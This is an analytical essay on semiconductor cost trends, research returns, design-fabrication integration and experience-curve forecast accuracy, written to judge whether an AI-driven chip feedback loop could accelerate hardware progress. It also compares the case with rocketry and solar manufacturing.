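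Part of the disagreement is about which costs to include. Intel's figures probably leave out research and development, whereas a company that orders chips must also pay to design them. Designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million in 2004 and $270 million in 2014, by one estimate. Spread over a million chips, $270 million adds $270 to the cost of each, but over 100 million chips it adds only $2.70. Cheaper design would therefore help most with chips that sell in small numbers.

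Flamm's evidence ends around 2019, before the 3-nanometre process that TSMC uses for Jalapeño. Epoch AI's finding that performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years covers more recent AI chips, but the gains come from better designs as well as cheaper transistors. Computing can therefore keep getting cheaper even if transistors don't, and we can't infer from this trend how much transistor costs are falling in 2026.

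### Prices, profit margins and technical progress

The rate at which memory prices fall has varied far more than the intervals between process nodes would suggest. DRAM prices fell by 17% a year in the early 1990s, fell by 46% a year in the late 1990s, and were roughly flat from 2011 to 2016.

Much of this variation came from profit margins. Between 1990 and 1995, the US memory maker Micron cut its cost per transistor by nearly 25% a year, but its price per transistor fell by only about 13% a year because its margin grew. In the late 1990s, its costs fell almost twice as fast as before and its margin shrank, so prices collapsed. The faster fall in costs fits the shorter node interval, but prices fell faster mostly because the margin shrank.

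A shrinking margin can look like faster technical progress for several years. Suppose a chip sells for twice its cost, and competition removes the whole margin over five years. This alone lowers the price by 13% a year, but the effect ends when the margin is gone. An experience curve fitted to prices would show a higher learning rate during those five years even if costs fell no faster than before.

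Aizcorbe (2002) found in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?* that Intel's margins on processors also shrank substantially in the 1990s. Most of the remaining price decline came from new and better processors, and very little from falling costs over the life of each processor.

When processor prices started to fall more slowly in 2001, technical progress had not obviously slowed. New nodes still arrived every two years, and one set of Intel data shows the cost per transistor of its leading processors falling at a steady rate of about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. But figures Intel published in 2015 show a decline of only 16% to 18% a year between 2002 and 2006, so the exact rate is uncertain.

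The later slowdown is harder to explain away, though economists disagree about its size. The official US price index for processors fell by around 50% a year in the late 1990s but by only 3% a year from 2011 to 2015. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, argues that the index became misleading because Intel changed its pricing. The index tracks the price of each model over time, but after 2006 Intel tended to leave a model's price unchanged and introduce better models alongside it. If a new $300 processor is twice as fast as an old $300 one, buyers get twice the performance for their money, but the index doesn't fall because neither model's price has changed. The paper's preferred index, based on measured performance, continued to fall rapidly, according to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*.

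Flamm disputes this result and attributes it to chip characteristics that the statistical model left out. The slowdown also appeared in markets that Intel's pricing policy did not directly affect. Memory prices stopped falling rapidly after 2011, and the quality-adjusted price of wafers from contract manufacturers fell by 16% in 2005 but only 8% in 2010. The slowdown was therefore probably real, even if the official processor index exaggerates it.

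### The growth of research effort

Sustaining Moore's law has required more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared growth in the number of transistors on a chip with the research effort behind it. It measured effort by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. By the 2010s, doubling the number of transistors in two years took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

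The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity in chipmaking, the rate of progress per researcher, fell by 6.8% a year. The rate of progress stayed about the same, so research effort must have grown by about 6.8% a year.

These data are less discouraging for a hardware loop than they may seem, because they imply research returns (r) of about 5. At that value, each doubling of chip performance raises the research needed for the next one by about 15%, which compounds to roughly an 18-fold increase over 21 doublings, or 42 years at Moore's pace. If AI had been doing the research, each doubling would have increased its research capacity by far more than 15%.

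Critics have questioned constant exponential growth as a benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that transistor density had already risen about 32-million-fold since 1970. Another doubling adds as much density as all the previous ones combined, so the need for far more researchers isn't surprising. This is a fair objection to the claim that researchers have become less productive, but it matters less for a feedback loop, because a chip that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers, however good chips already were.

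Objections to the research data matter more. Nintil questions which companies belong in the total, notes that Intel dominates it, and asks whether the companies became less efficient while ideas stayed equally hard to find. The measure also converts all spending into a number of researchers, so more expensive test equipment shows up as more researchers.

The choice of data can change the result considerably. In a January 2017 draft, Bloom and colleagues estimated that the number of researchers needed had grown 75-fold and that productivity had fallen by about 10% a year. Those figures would lower r from 5.1 to 3.5, even though the record of chip progress was the same.

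### How the choice of measure changes r

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, which the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) converts into growth of 35% a year. Dividing this logarithmic rate by research growth of 0.068 gives an r of 5.1. The definition of r uses cumulative research, but when research grows at a steady rate for long enough, the cumulative total grows at the same rate.

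Davidson and colleagues also start from an r of about 5, but theirs is for computation per dollar, including the cost of the energy that chips use. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because different measures of progress give very different values of r. The table divides each measure by the same research growth of 0.068 a year.

| Measure of progress | Logarithmic rate per year | r |
|---|---|---|
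| Cost of a transistor, 38-year record | 0.50 | 7.3 |
| Transistors per chip, doubling every two years | 0.35 | 5.1 |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips since the early 2010s | 0.28 | 4.1 |
| Transistors per area, doubling every three years | 0.23 | 3.4 |
| Intel's cost per transistor, 2002–2014 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| Official US processor prices, 2011–2015 | 0.03 | 0.4 |

The rows cover different periods, and research may have grown faster or slower than average in some of them, so the comparisons are rough. Transistors per chip can rise faster than transistors per area because chips can also get larger or use space better. Cost per transistor also depends on the price of processing silicon, so r can fall even when density keeps improving.

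The relevant measure for the chip technology loop is computation per dollar, since it determines how many AI researchers can run on a given budget. By this measure, r is about 4, well above the threshold of 1. Only the official processor index gives an r below 1, and it probably understates progress. But all of these calculations attribute the entire improvement to research, including any part that came from production.

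### One history, two exponents

Sahal's identity uses a different denominator. It divides the rate at which transistor costs fell by the growth rate of cumulative production, which gives a w of 0.86. Semiconductor Digest's *Using learning curve theory to redefine Moore's Law* (2003) used this approach to recast Moore's law as a learning curve.

Dividing the same cost decline by research growth gives an r of 7.3. This is about 8.6 times as large as w only because production grew about 8.6 times as fast as research. It does not mean that research was more important. Production and research may also both have contributed:

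yearly cost decline = b × growth of production + c × growth of research

Here b and c measure the causal effects of production and research. The three combinations in the table fit the historical record equally well but would give different results if either input grew twice as fast.

| Cause of the cost decline | b | c | Historical cost decline | If research growth doubles | If production growth doubles |
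|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production alone | 0.86 | 0 | 39% a year | 39% | 63% |
| Half each | 0.43 | 3.7 | 39% a year | 53% | 53% |
| Research alone | 0 | 7.3 | 39% a year | 63% | 39% |

The equation leaves out other causes, such as progress in other industries, and assumes that research and production can each lower costs without the other. If testing new ideas requires large production runs, doubling research alone would achieve less than the table suggests.

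The history of individual generations makes the first row unlikely. Production experience rarely carried over from one generation of memory chips to the next, and even within a generation, yields depended on how many engineers worked on them. This suggests that research played a substantial role. But production also mattered in ways an estimate of learning would miss, because sales paid for new nodes and a large market justified their cost. AI could make progress less dependent on sales by making research cheaper, but someone would still have to pay for the equipment.

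Neither r nor w measures delays. Suppose each year's research affected chips only ten years later. If research grew at a steady rate, it would have grown just as fast ten years earlier, so dividing the two growth rates would still give the same r. An r of 5 could therefore describe a loop that takes one year or one that takes ten. For improvements that require a new node, the intervals between nodes are better evidence of the delay, and even during the fastest period they were about two years.

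## Did closing the loop between design, fabrication and use speed up improvement?

Chipmakers had already been using computers to design new ones for decades when new process nodes were arriving every two years. They have also combined design and fabrication in one company, split them between companies, and moved development closer to production. These changes, and faster cycles in rocketry and solar manufacturing, offer some evidence about whether closing the loop speeds up progress.

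### Chips that helped design chips

Until the mid-1970s, engineers did each step of chip design by hand. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, few enough for a small team to draw. As chips grew, drawing them became too slow and error-prone, so companies wrote programs that placed the components and routed the wires between them. Logic synthesis software spread from the late 1980s. A designer describes what a circuit should do in something like a programming language, and the software chooses the logic gates and connects them.

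If using chips to design their successors had sped up progress, the number of transistors on a chip should have started doubling faster.

| Period | First chip | Last chip | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1989 | Intel 4004, 2,300 transistors | Intel 486, 1.2 million | 9.0 | 2.0 years |
| 1989–2022 | Intel 486, 1.2 million | Nvidia H100, 80 billion | 16.0 | 2.1 years |

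The doubling time barely changed, even though most of the first period came before logic synthesis and most of the second came after it. The comparison is rough because it uses three chips, and some of the growth came from making chips larger. Transistor density did grow faster in the second period, doubling about every 2.4 years instead of about every 3.5. But design software doesn't shrink transistors, so the shorter node intervals that Flamm traces to SEMATECH's roadmap are a more likely cause.

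The record therefore shows no level shift or rate change that we can attribute to design software. But without the software, progress would almost certainly have slowed, because nobody could draw 80 billion transistors by hand. In the 1990s, SEMATECH estimated that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58% a year, while the number that one designer could handle was growing by 21%. At 21% a year, a designer's output grows 45-fold in 20 years. Even so, design teams would have had to grow by about 31% a year to keep up, unless they reused old circuits or filled more of the chip with repetitive ones such as memory.

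Faster computers also save less and less time when people do the rest of the work. Suppose a new generation of chips takes 24 months, and engineers spend 6 of those months waiting for computers to finish calculations. Doubling the speed of the computers shortens the generation to 21 months, and doubling it again shortens it to 19.5. Even infinitely fast computers would leave 18 months of other work, so progress could become at most a third faster and would not keep accelerating. In practice, larger designs needed more computation, which used up much of the time saved.

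Past automation also affects how we should interpret the research returns of chips. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, which leaves out the growing amount of computing that a dollar buys. Suppose computers always did 10% of chip research, as defined in the earlier formula for partial automation, and their work doubled every two years. Research input would then have grown at a logarithmic rate of 0.096 a year instead of 0.068, which lowers r from 5.1 to 3.6. The share of research that AI would have to do before progress accelerated would rise from 20% to 28%. If computers did 20% of the research, r would be 2.8 and the threshold would be 36%.

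### Engelbart and UberTool

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether better tools could set off a sudden takeoff, in exchanges later published as a book. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which picks tools that help improve one another. It repeatedly uses the improved tools to improve the set further, so quickly that it can more or less take over the world.

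Hanson asked what would make such a plan believable, and then described the person who had come closest to trying it. In 1962, the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another. His team built many of them, and in 1968 it showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco. The team had started early, had skilled members, and had correctly predicted many of the tools that would matter, but it never pulled far ahead of everyone else. Hanson's example therefore suggests that a plan like UberTool's is very unlikely to work.

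Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. The mouse made people more productive, but it did not make them much better at inventing the next productivity tool. For example, if a new tool makes a team 10% more productive, and each gain leads to a further gain a tenth as large, the gains of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on add up to only 11.1%. The loop therefore adds little to the original improvement. The loop would sustain itself only if each gain led to another of about the same size.

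Yudkowsky's reply also applies to chip design. Engineers got much faster computers, but they did not think any faster, and the loop still depended on them. If AI did their work, better chips would speed up the thinking as well as the calculations. This is a good reason not to treat the steady record of chip design as strong evidence against a fully automated loop.

The computer industry as a whole may be a better example than Engelbart's team, because it arguably built UberTool eventually. Modern engineers depend on computers, networks and software for almost everything they do, including designing new processors. This test was much larger than one laboratory and ran for decades. The number of transistors per chip still doubled about every two years throughout, so the history gives little support to the idea that better tools alone produce acceleration while people do most of the research.

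Replacing the engineers with AI would still leave the time the fab takes to process wafers. If the 18 months of other work in the earlier example consist of 12 months of human thinking and 6 months of wafer processing, AI could make generations at most four times as fast unless it also sped up the fab.

### Design and fabrication in one company

Early chip designers worked alongside the physicists and engineers who ran the fabs. In the late 1970s, Carver Mead and Lynn Conway developed simplified design rules that let people design chips without knowing the details of fabrication. A US government programme then helped universities design chips and have them made elsewhere. This opened the loop organisationally by separating designers from fabs, but it also let many more people design chips.

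Companies also increasingly separated design from fabrication. Macher, Mowery and Di Minin report in *Semiconductors* that hundreds of fabless companies entered the industry after 1980, and that their share of its revenue rose from just under 4% in 1994 to more than 15% in 2004. New nodes arrived unusually quickly during those years, so the separation did not visibly slow the industry. However, large integrated companies still developed many of the most advanced processes.

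There are good reasons to expect integration to help with some problems. *Technical Dialog as an Incentive for Vertical Integration in the Semiconductor Industry* (Monteverde, 1995) argued that a single company is more efficient when designers and fab engineers need a lot of open-ended discussion. The market research firm VLSI Research (1997) pointed out that companies with their own fabs can adapt the manufacturing process to a product, whereas fabless companies have to adapt the product to the process.

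*Technological Development and the Boundaries of the Firm* (Macher, 2006) tested this idea on semiconductor manufacturers. Integrated companies did better when a technical problem was complex and hard to define, while specialised companies did better when it was simple and well defined. For example, when a new chip fails, it may be hard to tell whether the design or the process is at fault, so the people responsible for each have to investigate together. If a chip only has to follow a set of tested rules, a specialised manufacturer can make it without much discussion.

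This may be why neither kind of company has replaced the other. According to business strategy researcher Constance Helfat, whose work is described in Tuck School of Business' *What Managers Can Learn From the Microchip Industry*, a successful new technology usually becomes standardised, which allows specialised manufacturers to enter the market and compete on cost. An integrated company's advantage in developing a technology can therefore fade as the technology matures.

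### How far ahead were integrated memory makers?

The best measurements of this advantage come from DRAM. Kapoor and Adner (2012), in *What Firms Make vs. What They Know*, studied the 36 companies that sold DRAM on the open market between 1974 and 2005, over 12 generations from 4 kilobits to 1 gigabit. Some companies made their own photomasks, and others bought them. Masks are a useful test of integration because fabs use them to print the chip design onto wafers, and engineers often have to revise them. One technical manager said that a new chip usually needed three or four mask redesigns between the laboratory and production.

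Companies that made their own masks brought new generations to market sooner. Their advantage was larger when the masks, the printing machines and the light-sensitive chemical (the resist) had to work together in a new way. The 64-kilobit generation, for instance, required machines that scanned light across the wafer instead of exposing the whole wafer at once, which changed how machine and mask interacted. A 2009 draft of the study gives the average delays.

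| Type of technological change | Delay for companies that bought masks | Delay if they knew more about masks and resist |
|---|---|---|
| Better components that worked together as before | 2.5 quarters | 1 quarter |
| Components that worked together in a new way | 5 quarters | 2.7 quarters |

Kapoor and Adner measured knowledge by counting patents, and the last column is for a company whose knowledge of both components was one standard deviation above average. Companies with this much knowledge avoided roughly half of the delay or more, so they could get much of the benefit of integration without owning a mask shop.

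Large companies were more likely to make their own masks, and they may have been faster for other reasons. The researchers corrected statistically for such differences, assuming that the number of independent mask suppliers affected a company's speed relative to its rivals only by affecting whether it bought masks. This assumption is plausible but hard to verify.

The advantage looks like a level shift. DRAM prices fell by an average of 36% a year, so a lead of 2.5 quarters over a rival corresponds to a price fall of about 24%, and a lead of five quarters to about 43%. These are large differences in a competitive market, but they don't imply that integrated companies improved faster.

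If they had, their lead would have grown with each generation. New generations arrived about every 2.6 years, so a company that fell another 2.5 quarters behind each time would have been a full generation behind after about four generations. The average delay over the whole period was much smaller. Some of the slowest companies left the market, which would hide part of any growing gap, but the companies that remained mostly kept pace with the leaders.

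More integration might not have sped up the industry's leaders either. In 10 of the 12 generations, the first company to market already made its own masks. If the other companies had done the same, they might have caught up, but the first chip of each generation could still have come out on the same date.

### Moving development closer to production

The feedback loop can be long even within one company, because the development fab and the production fab can be far apart and use different equipment. Appleyard and colleagues compared how two companies, under the pseudonyms Supreme Technologies and Multiplex Electronics, handled this problem.

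Supreme planned to develop a new memory process in two years, but it took about three. Roughly 90% of the steps were new, compared with 50–55% in a typical new process. The development fab was small and had only one each of several critical machines, so experiments had to wait. Supreme also sent test chips abroad for packaging, which delayed reliability testing. Less than six months before the transfer, managers chose a different production fab, which used wafers of another size.

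Multiplex instead developed each process in a fab that could also produce chips on a commercial scale. By the time it transferred a process, this fab was processing up to seven times as many wafers a week as Supreme's development fabs, so engineers could find problems that appear only at high volume. Staff from the next production fab spent six months to a year there, learning how to increase output. Multiplex expected the receiving fab to come within 1% of the original fab's yield at the time of the transfer.

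This arrangement resembles the single building that Musk wants for Terafab, but it had drawbacks. Multiplex took about six years to introduce its policy of using identical equipment and procedures everywhere. Production engineers needed a committee's approval to change a process, and the company sometimes delayed buying better machines because it could not install them in every fab.

We can't tell from the comparison how much time Multiplex's approach saved, because the two companies were making different kinds of chips and Supreme's project was unusually ambitious. Multiplex tried to keep at least 70% of the steps and equipment from one process to the next, which made each new process easier to introduce but may have limited how much it improved on the last.

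This trade-off matters for any plan to shorten generations. A company that doubles performance every three years improves it by 26% a year. If it moves to two-year generations that each improve performance by 59%, the yearly rate is still 26%. Supreme's delay was a loss, but avoiding such delays raises the long-term rate only if smaller, faster steps add up to more progress than larger, slower ones.

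*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that keeping the two fabs close together helps, but this finding has a similar limitation. The study measured defects in individual processes, so it doesn't show that new processes arrived more often.

### Intel, TSMC and joint optimisation

Intel is a prominent test of whether integration leads to lasting gains. Its manufacturing was ahead of its competitors' for many years. If integration had permanently raised its rate of progress, its lead over companies that divided the work should have kept growing.

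Intel designed and made its own chips, but TSMC and its customers overtook it. Phones with chips from TSMC's 7-nanometre process went on sale in 2018, a year before Intel's roughly comparable 10-nanometre process reached high-volume production. Intel later paid TSMC to make some of its processors. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, describes each generation of manufacturing process as a new contest in which the leader can fall behind. That description fits this history better than the idea that integrated companies have a permanent advantage.

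One reversal is still weak evidence against integration. Intel had tried for an unusually large increase in transistor density in a single node, much as Supreme had tried to introduce too many new steps at once. TSMC also benefited from large demand for phone chips, which let it spread the cost of new equipment over more production. Samsung, which was also integrated, competed at the leading edge too, so two companies with broadly similar structures had different problems.

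TSMC's customers also get some of the benefits of integration without owning a fab. Their engineers work with TSMC's on joint optimisation of design and process, in which each side changes its part to suit the other. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Process engineers propose rules for a new node, such as how close together two wires can be.
2. Designers use these rules to lay out standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which they build most of a chip's logic.
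3. Both groups estimate the size, speed, power use and yield of a test design.
4. They find the rules that cause the most trouble, and change either the process or the cells.

For example, designers measure a cell's height by the number of parallel wiring tracks that fit across it. If process engineers find a way to connect transistors in less space, designers might reduce the height from nine tracks to six. The cell then takes up a third less area, even though the wires are no narrower.

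A gain like this is a one-time improvement, because designers can't keep removing three tracks. But a long series of different gains can help maintain the usual rate of progress when transistors become harder to shrink.

Companies may now depend more on this kind of cooperation. Semiconductor Engineering's *Intel Vs. Samsung Vs. TSMC* describes the three manufacturers as following increasingly separate paths, whereas the industry used to share a single roadmap. Each group of companies could move faster by working more closely together, but equipment suppliers might then have to support several technologies at once. The shared roadmap, which coordinated separate companies, is the clearest case in chipmaking where better coordination coincided with a change in the rate of improvement.

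### Faster turnaround in rocketry

SpaceX greatly reduced the time between flights of the same Falcon 9 booster, the rocket's large first stage. The Falcon 9 first flew in 2010, and SpaceX landed a booster in 2015. In March 2017, it launched a booster for the second time, after almost a year on the ground. By 2025, SpaceX had cut its shortest turnaround to nine days.

SpaceX launched 3 Falcon rockets in 2013, 18 in 2017 and 134 in 2024. Launches grew by about 57% a year up to 2017 and about 33% a year afterwards. Fast percentage growth is easier from a small base, so these figures do not show that reuse caused the slowdown. Without reuse, the company would have had to build more than a hundred new boosters in 2024.

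Prices changed much less. SpaceX listed a standard Falcon 9 launch at $62 million in 2017 and about $70 million in 2024. Adjusted for US inflation, the price fell by about 12%, or less than 2% a year. SpaceX's costs probably fell further. Musk said in 2020 that an additional launch could cost the company as little as $15 million, but it had few competitors and so had little reason to pass on its savings.

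A much larger fall in price came earlier. Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA, calculated in 2018 that launches cost an average of $18,500 per kilogram between 1970 and 2000, compared with $2,700 for Falcon 9. The Falcon 9 figure is somewhat too low, because it divides the list price by a payload that the rocket can carry only if SpaceX doesn't recover the booster. By the same method, the 2013 version of Falcon 9 cost about $4,300 per kilogram. Most of the fall therefore came before SpaceX landed a booster, and must have had causes other than reuse, such as a simpler design and cheaper manufacturing.

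Reuse probably produced a one-time drop in SpaceX's costs, since the company no longer had to build a new booster for each flight. The public record does not show a lasting increase in how fast those costs fell. The effect of reuse is also hard to separate from that of demand, because about two thirds of SpaceX's launches in 2024 carried satellites for its own internet service, and few other companies could have filled so many rockets.

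A company can also speed up turnaround without speeding up redesign. SpaceX introduced major new versions of Falcon 9 in 2013, 2015 and 2018, and then made only smaller changes while launches became far more frequent. Its engineers learned from inspecting flown boosters, but mostly used that knowledge to fly the same design more often. Similarly, a chip company that cut the time from factory to data centre would get its chips into use sooner, but might not design their successors any faster.

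### Faster redesign in solar manufacturing

Solar manufacturers started to replace their main product design more often. For decades, most silicon solar cells had a plain aluminium layer across the back. In 2019, a design called PERC became the most common type in China, which makes most of the world's cells. PERC adds a thin layer that reflects light back into the cell and reduces electrical losses. Another design, TOPCon, overtook it about five years later, in 2024.

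Solar module prices appear to have fallen more slowly after 2019, when they should have fallen faster if shorter generations had sped up improvement. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, module prices in Europe fell by about 90% in the ten years to the end of 2019, or about 21% a year. Wholesale prices then fell from roughly 22 US cents per watt to 10 by the end of 2024, or about 15% a year.

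Neither period gives a clean measure of technical progress. Purified silicon had been scarce in the 2000s, so prices had further to fall once manufacturers expanded supply. Silicon and shipping became expensive again in 2021, and by 2024 manufacturers had built so much capacity that many were selling modules at a loss. Government support also changed. With only two changes of design to study, we can't rule out a modest benefit from faster redesign, but we see no sign of a large one.

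The size of each improvement helps explain why. A typical PERC cell converts about 23.5% of the energy in sunlight into electricity and a TOPCon cell about 25.5%, so a TOPCon cell of the same size produces about 8% more power. If it costs the same to make, the cost per watt falls by about 7%, or only about 1.5% a year over five years.

Other improvements contributed more to the total fall in solar module costs. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik found in 2018 that better module efficiency accounted for almost a quarter of the fall between 1980 and 2012. Much of the rest came from cheaper materials and larger factories. Halving the time between cell designs would not by itself make factories larger or silicon cheaper.

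Even if manufacturers could introduce an improvement like TOPCon every year, they could not do so for long. Ordinary silicon cells have a theoretical maximum efficiency of about 29%, which leaves room for fewer than two more gains of 8%. Faster redesign would deliver those gains sooner, but manufacturers would then need a different kind of cell to raise efficiency further.

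## How accurate are forecasts made from experience curves?

To tell whether a feedback loop has changed the pace of improvement, we need to know how much costs normally differ from forecasts. Swings in solar module prices, for example, could easily hide a modest benefit from faster redesign.

### Testing forecasts on the past

Hindcasting tests a forecasting method by using earlier data to predict later values that are already known. For example, a researcher might fit Wright's law to DRAM costs up to 1985, forecast the cost in 1990, compare the forecast with the actual cost, and repeat this from every other possible starting year. This is a stricter test than checking how well a curve fits the whole record, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly.

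Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas in this way on 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with the generalised Moore's law close behind. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

The researchers dropped one formula, which combined Wright's law with a time trend, from the comparison because its forecast errors were large and inconsistent. It had fitted past data well, so the errors were a sign of overfitting. Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025) warn in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* that models with further causes, such as research spending, may have the same problem. That would make a hardware loop harder to forecast, because a useful model would have to separate the effects of production from those of research.

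Even the better formulas have wide margins of error. Nagy and colleagues used a time trend fitted to data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected a typical error of a factor of two in either direction for 2020 and about five for 2030.

### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the size of these errors and tested it on 53 technologies. They used the generalised Moore's law but treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk. Each year, cost changes by its average rate plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from wherever cost has ended up. If a shortage raises the cost by 10%, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%. The variance of the forecast error, in logarithms, is

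variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes in the record, and K is the standard deviation of those changes. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is the typical size of a forecast error.

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds K² to the variance, so τ years add τ × K². The second term comes from uncertainty about the trend. The average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. An error in that average is multiplied by τ over the forecast, so it adds τ² × K²/m to the variance. If the record has five yearly changes, a forecast 20 years ahead has a variance of 20K² from shocks and 80K² from the uncertain trend. With 37 changes, the trend contributes about 11K².

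For most of their tests, Farmer and Lafond used six years of data at a time, making 8,212 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice what it predicted. This is probably because shocks persist, so an unusually slow year tends to be followed by another. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress was also slightly slower than forecast, though few records were long enough to test this.

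The errors shrank when Farmer and Lafond used longer records, by about as much as they would if the underlying trends were stable. Some technologies had clear breaks in their trends, but not often enough to make forecasting useless. The test was a little easier than real forecasting because the researchers left out 13 technologies that had not significantly improved over their full records. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to leave out.

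### Would a doubled pace stand out?

We can use the formula to ask how unusual it would be for chips to improve twice as fast for five years. The cost of a transistor fell at an average logarithmic rate of 0.498 a year, with K = 0.24 and m = 37. The expected fall over five years is therefore 2.49, or about 12-fold, and

variance = 0.24² × (5 + 25/37) = 0.327

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.57. At twice the old pace, the natural log of cost would fall by 4.98, which is about a 145-fold drop in cost. That log decline is 2.49 larger than forecast, or more than four standard errors. DRAM costs were more erratic, with K = 0.383, so a doubled pace would be only about 2.4 standard errors from the forecast.

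These figures still treat each year's shock as independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond's correction uses a number θ, which measures how much of one year's shock carries over into the next year's change:

variance = K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

If θ is 0, this is the same as the original formula. A value of 0.63 best matched the errors in the hindcasts.

| Five years ahead | Transistors | DRAM |
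|---|---|---|
| Expected fall in cost (logarithm) | 2.49 | 2.23 |
| Standard error, independent shocks | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Distance to a doubled pace, in standard errors | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Standard error, correlated shocks | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Distance to a doubled pace, in standard errors | 3.3 | 1.9 |

After the correction, a doubled pace would still be distinguishable from forecast error for transistors, but not clearly for DRAM. It would make DRAM 86 times cheaper, which is within the 95% forecast range of about 12% more expensive to nearly 100 times cheaper. The doubled pace would have to last about six years to move DRAM two standard errors from its forecast.

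The correction may be too large for chips. The estimates of θ from their own records are 0.19 for transistors and 0.14 for DRAM. With these values, a doubled pace would be 3.8 standard errors away for transistors and 2.2 for DRAM. But single records are usually too short to measure θ well, and the hindcasts as a whole were inconsistent with an average value of 0.25.

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If production causes half of the decline in DRAM's cost, doubling the growth rate of spending raises the yearly decline from 0.44 to 0.54. After five years, the cost would be only about 0.4 standard errors below the forecast. It would never fall two standard errors below, however long the faster pace lasted, because 36 years of volatile data leave too much uncertainty about the old trend.

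We have to guess K, the size of the shocks, for AI chips, whose performance per dollar has grown at a logarithmic rate of about 0.28 a year since the early 2010s. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks, and the line they fitted gives a K of about 0.23 at this rate. With that K and 14 yearly changes on record, doubling the pace for five years would put performance per dollar about 1.8 standard errors above the forecast. If AI chips were instead as steady as transistors relative to their average pace, the gap would be about 3 standard errors.

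### Why knowing production helped so little

Lafond and colleagues extended this method to Wright's law and tested it on 51 products. They based the Wright's law forecasts on actual cumulative production for every future year, which a real forecaster would not know. Even so, these forecasts were only slightly better than those of the time trend.

This happened because cumulative production grew so smoothly that it added little information beyond the date. Using Wright's law instead of a time trend only slightly reduced the standard deviation of the unexplained yearly shocks, from 0.240 to 0.226 for transistors and from 0.383 to 0.380 for DRAM. When one law forecast too much progress, the other usually did too.

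The near tie is therefore not evidence that production has little effect on cost. If production does lower costs, Wright's law would have a clearer advantage had production growth fluctuated more. Fluctuations would also make the exponent, w, easier to estimate.

Using Wright's law to forecast the cost in a given year requires forecasting production first. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) reports a method whose forecasts of deployment are typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead. A factor-of-two error in forecast cumulative production makes the cost forecast wrong by a factor of 1.8 for transistors and 1.6 for DRAM, even when w is exactly right.

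That method is for technologies whose adoption follows an S-curve, which starts out roughly exponential and then levels off. A chip production loop might eventually follow one too, but its growth rate would first have to rise, so past S-curves may be a poor guide to its early years.

### Forecasts of faster production

If production has grown and will grow at steady rates, the error variance for Wright's law is

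variance = σ² × (τ + (τ²/m) × (future growth / past growth)²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, like K in the earlier formula, and growth is the logarithmic growth rate of cumulative production. The second term comes from uncertainty about w. It increases with future growth because a small error in the estimated effect of each doubling of production adds up over more doublings. The ratio of growth rates is squared, so doubling future growth quadruples this part of the variance.

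For transistors, doubling production growth raises the standard error from 0.54 to 0.63 for forecasts five years ahead, and from 1.25 to 1.80 for forecasts twenty years ahead. These figures leave out the correction for correlated shocks. The five-year increase is fairly small because 38 years of data give a reasonably good estimate of w. The increase would be much larger for a new kind of chip with a short record.

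However, the formula covers only uncertainty about the size of w. It assumes that production causes the whole decline in cost, and an error in that assumption could matter more. Wright's law predicts that the natural log of transistor costs will fall by 4.98 over five years if production growth doubles. If production causes only half of the decline, it will fall by about 3.74. The forecast cost would then be too low by a factor of 3.5, or two standard errors, even with a perfect estimate of w.

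Hindcasts can't show how likely this mistake is. Nagy and colleagues point out that their database has too few departures from exponential growth to show which law is right when production growth suddenly rises. Experience-curve forecasts are therefore least reliable when production accelerates, the case that matters most for a hardware loop.

Forecasters also have to decide which production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that defensible choices led to materially different cost forecasts for electrolysers, even at the same learning rate. Suppose a company has made 1 million chips of a new type, the industry has made 100 million similar ones, and the learning rate is 20%. If the new type has its own experience curve, making another million will cut its cost by 20%. If all the chips share one curve, it will cut the cost by only about 0.3%.

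### Experts against models

Experts may know about developments that have not yet affected costs, such as a promising laboratory result or a planned factory. In principle, they could use this knowledge to predict a break in the trend that extrapolating from past costs would not reveal.

To see whether they do better in practice, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared earlier forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The experts had given ranges of possible costs in structured surveys. The researchers made the competing forecasts with four models, based on either time or deployment, using only data from before each forecast. The comparison covered nuclear power, solar modules, onshore and offshore wind, and two types of electrolyser, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology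 costs?*

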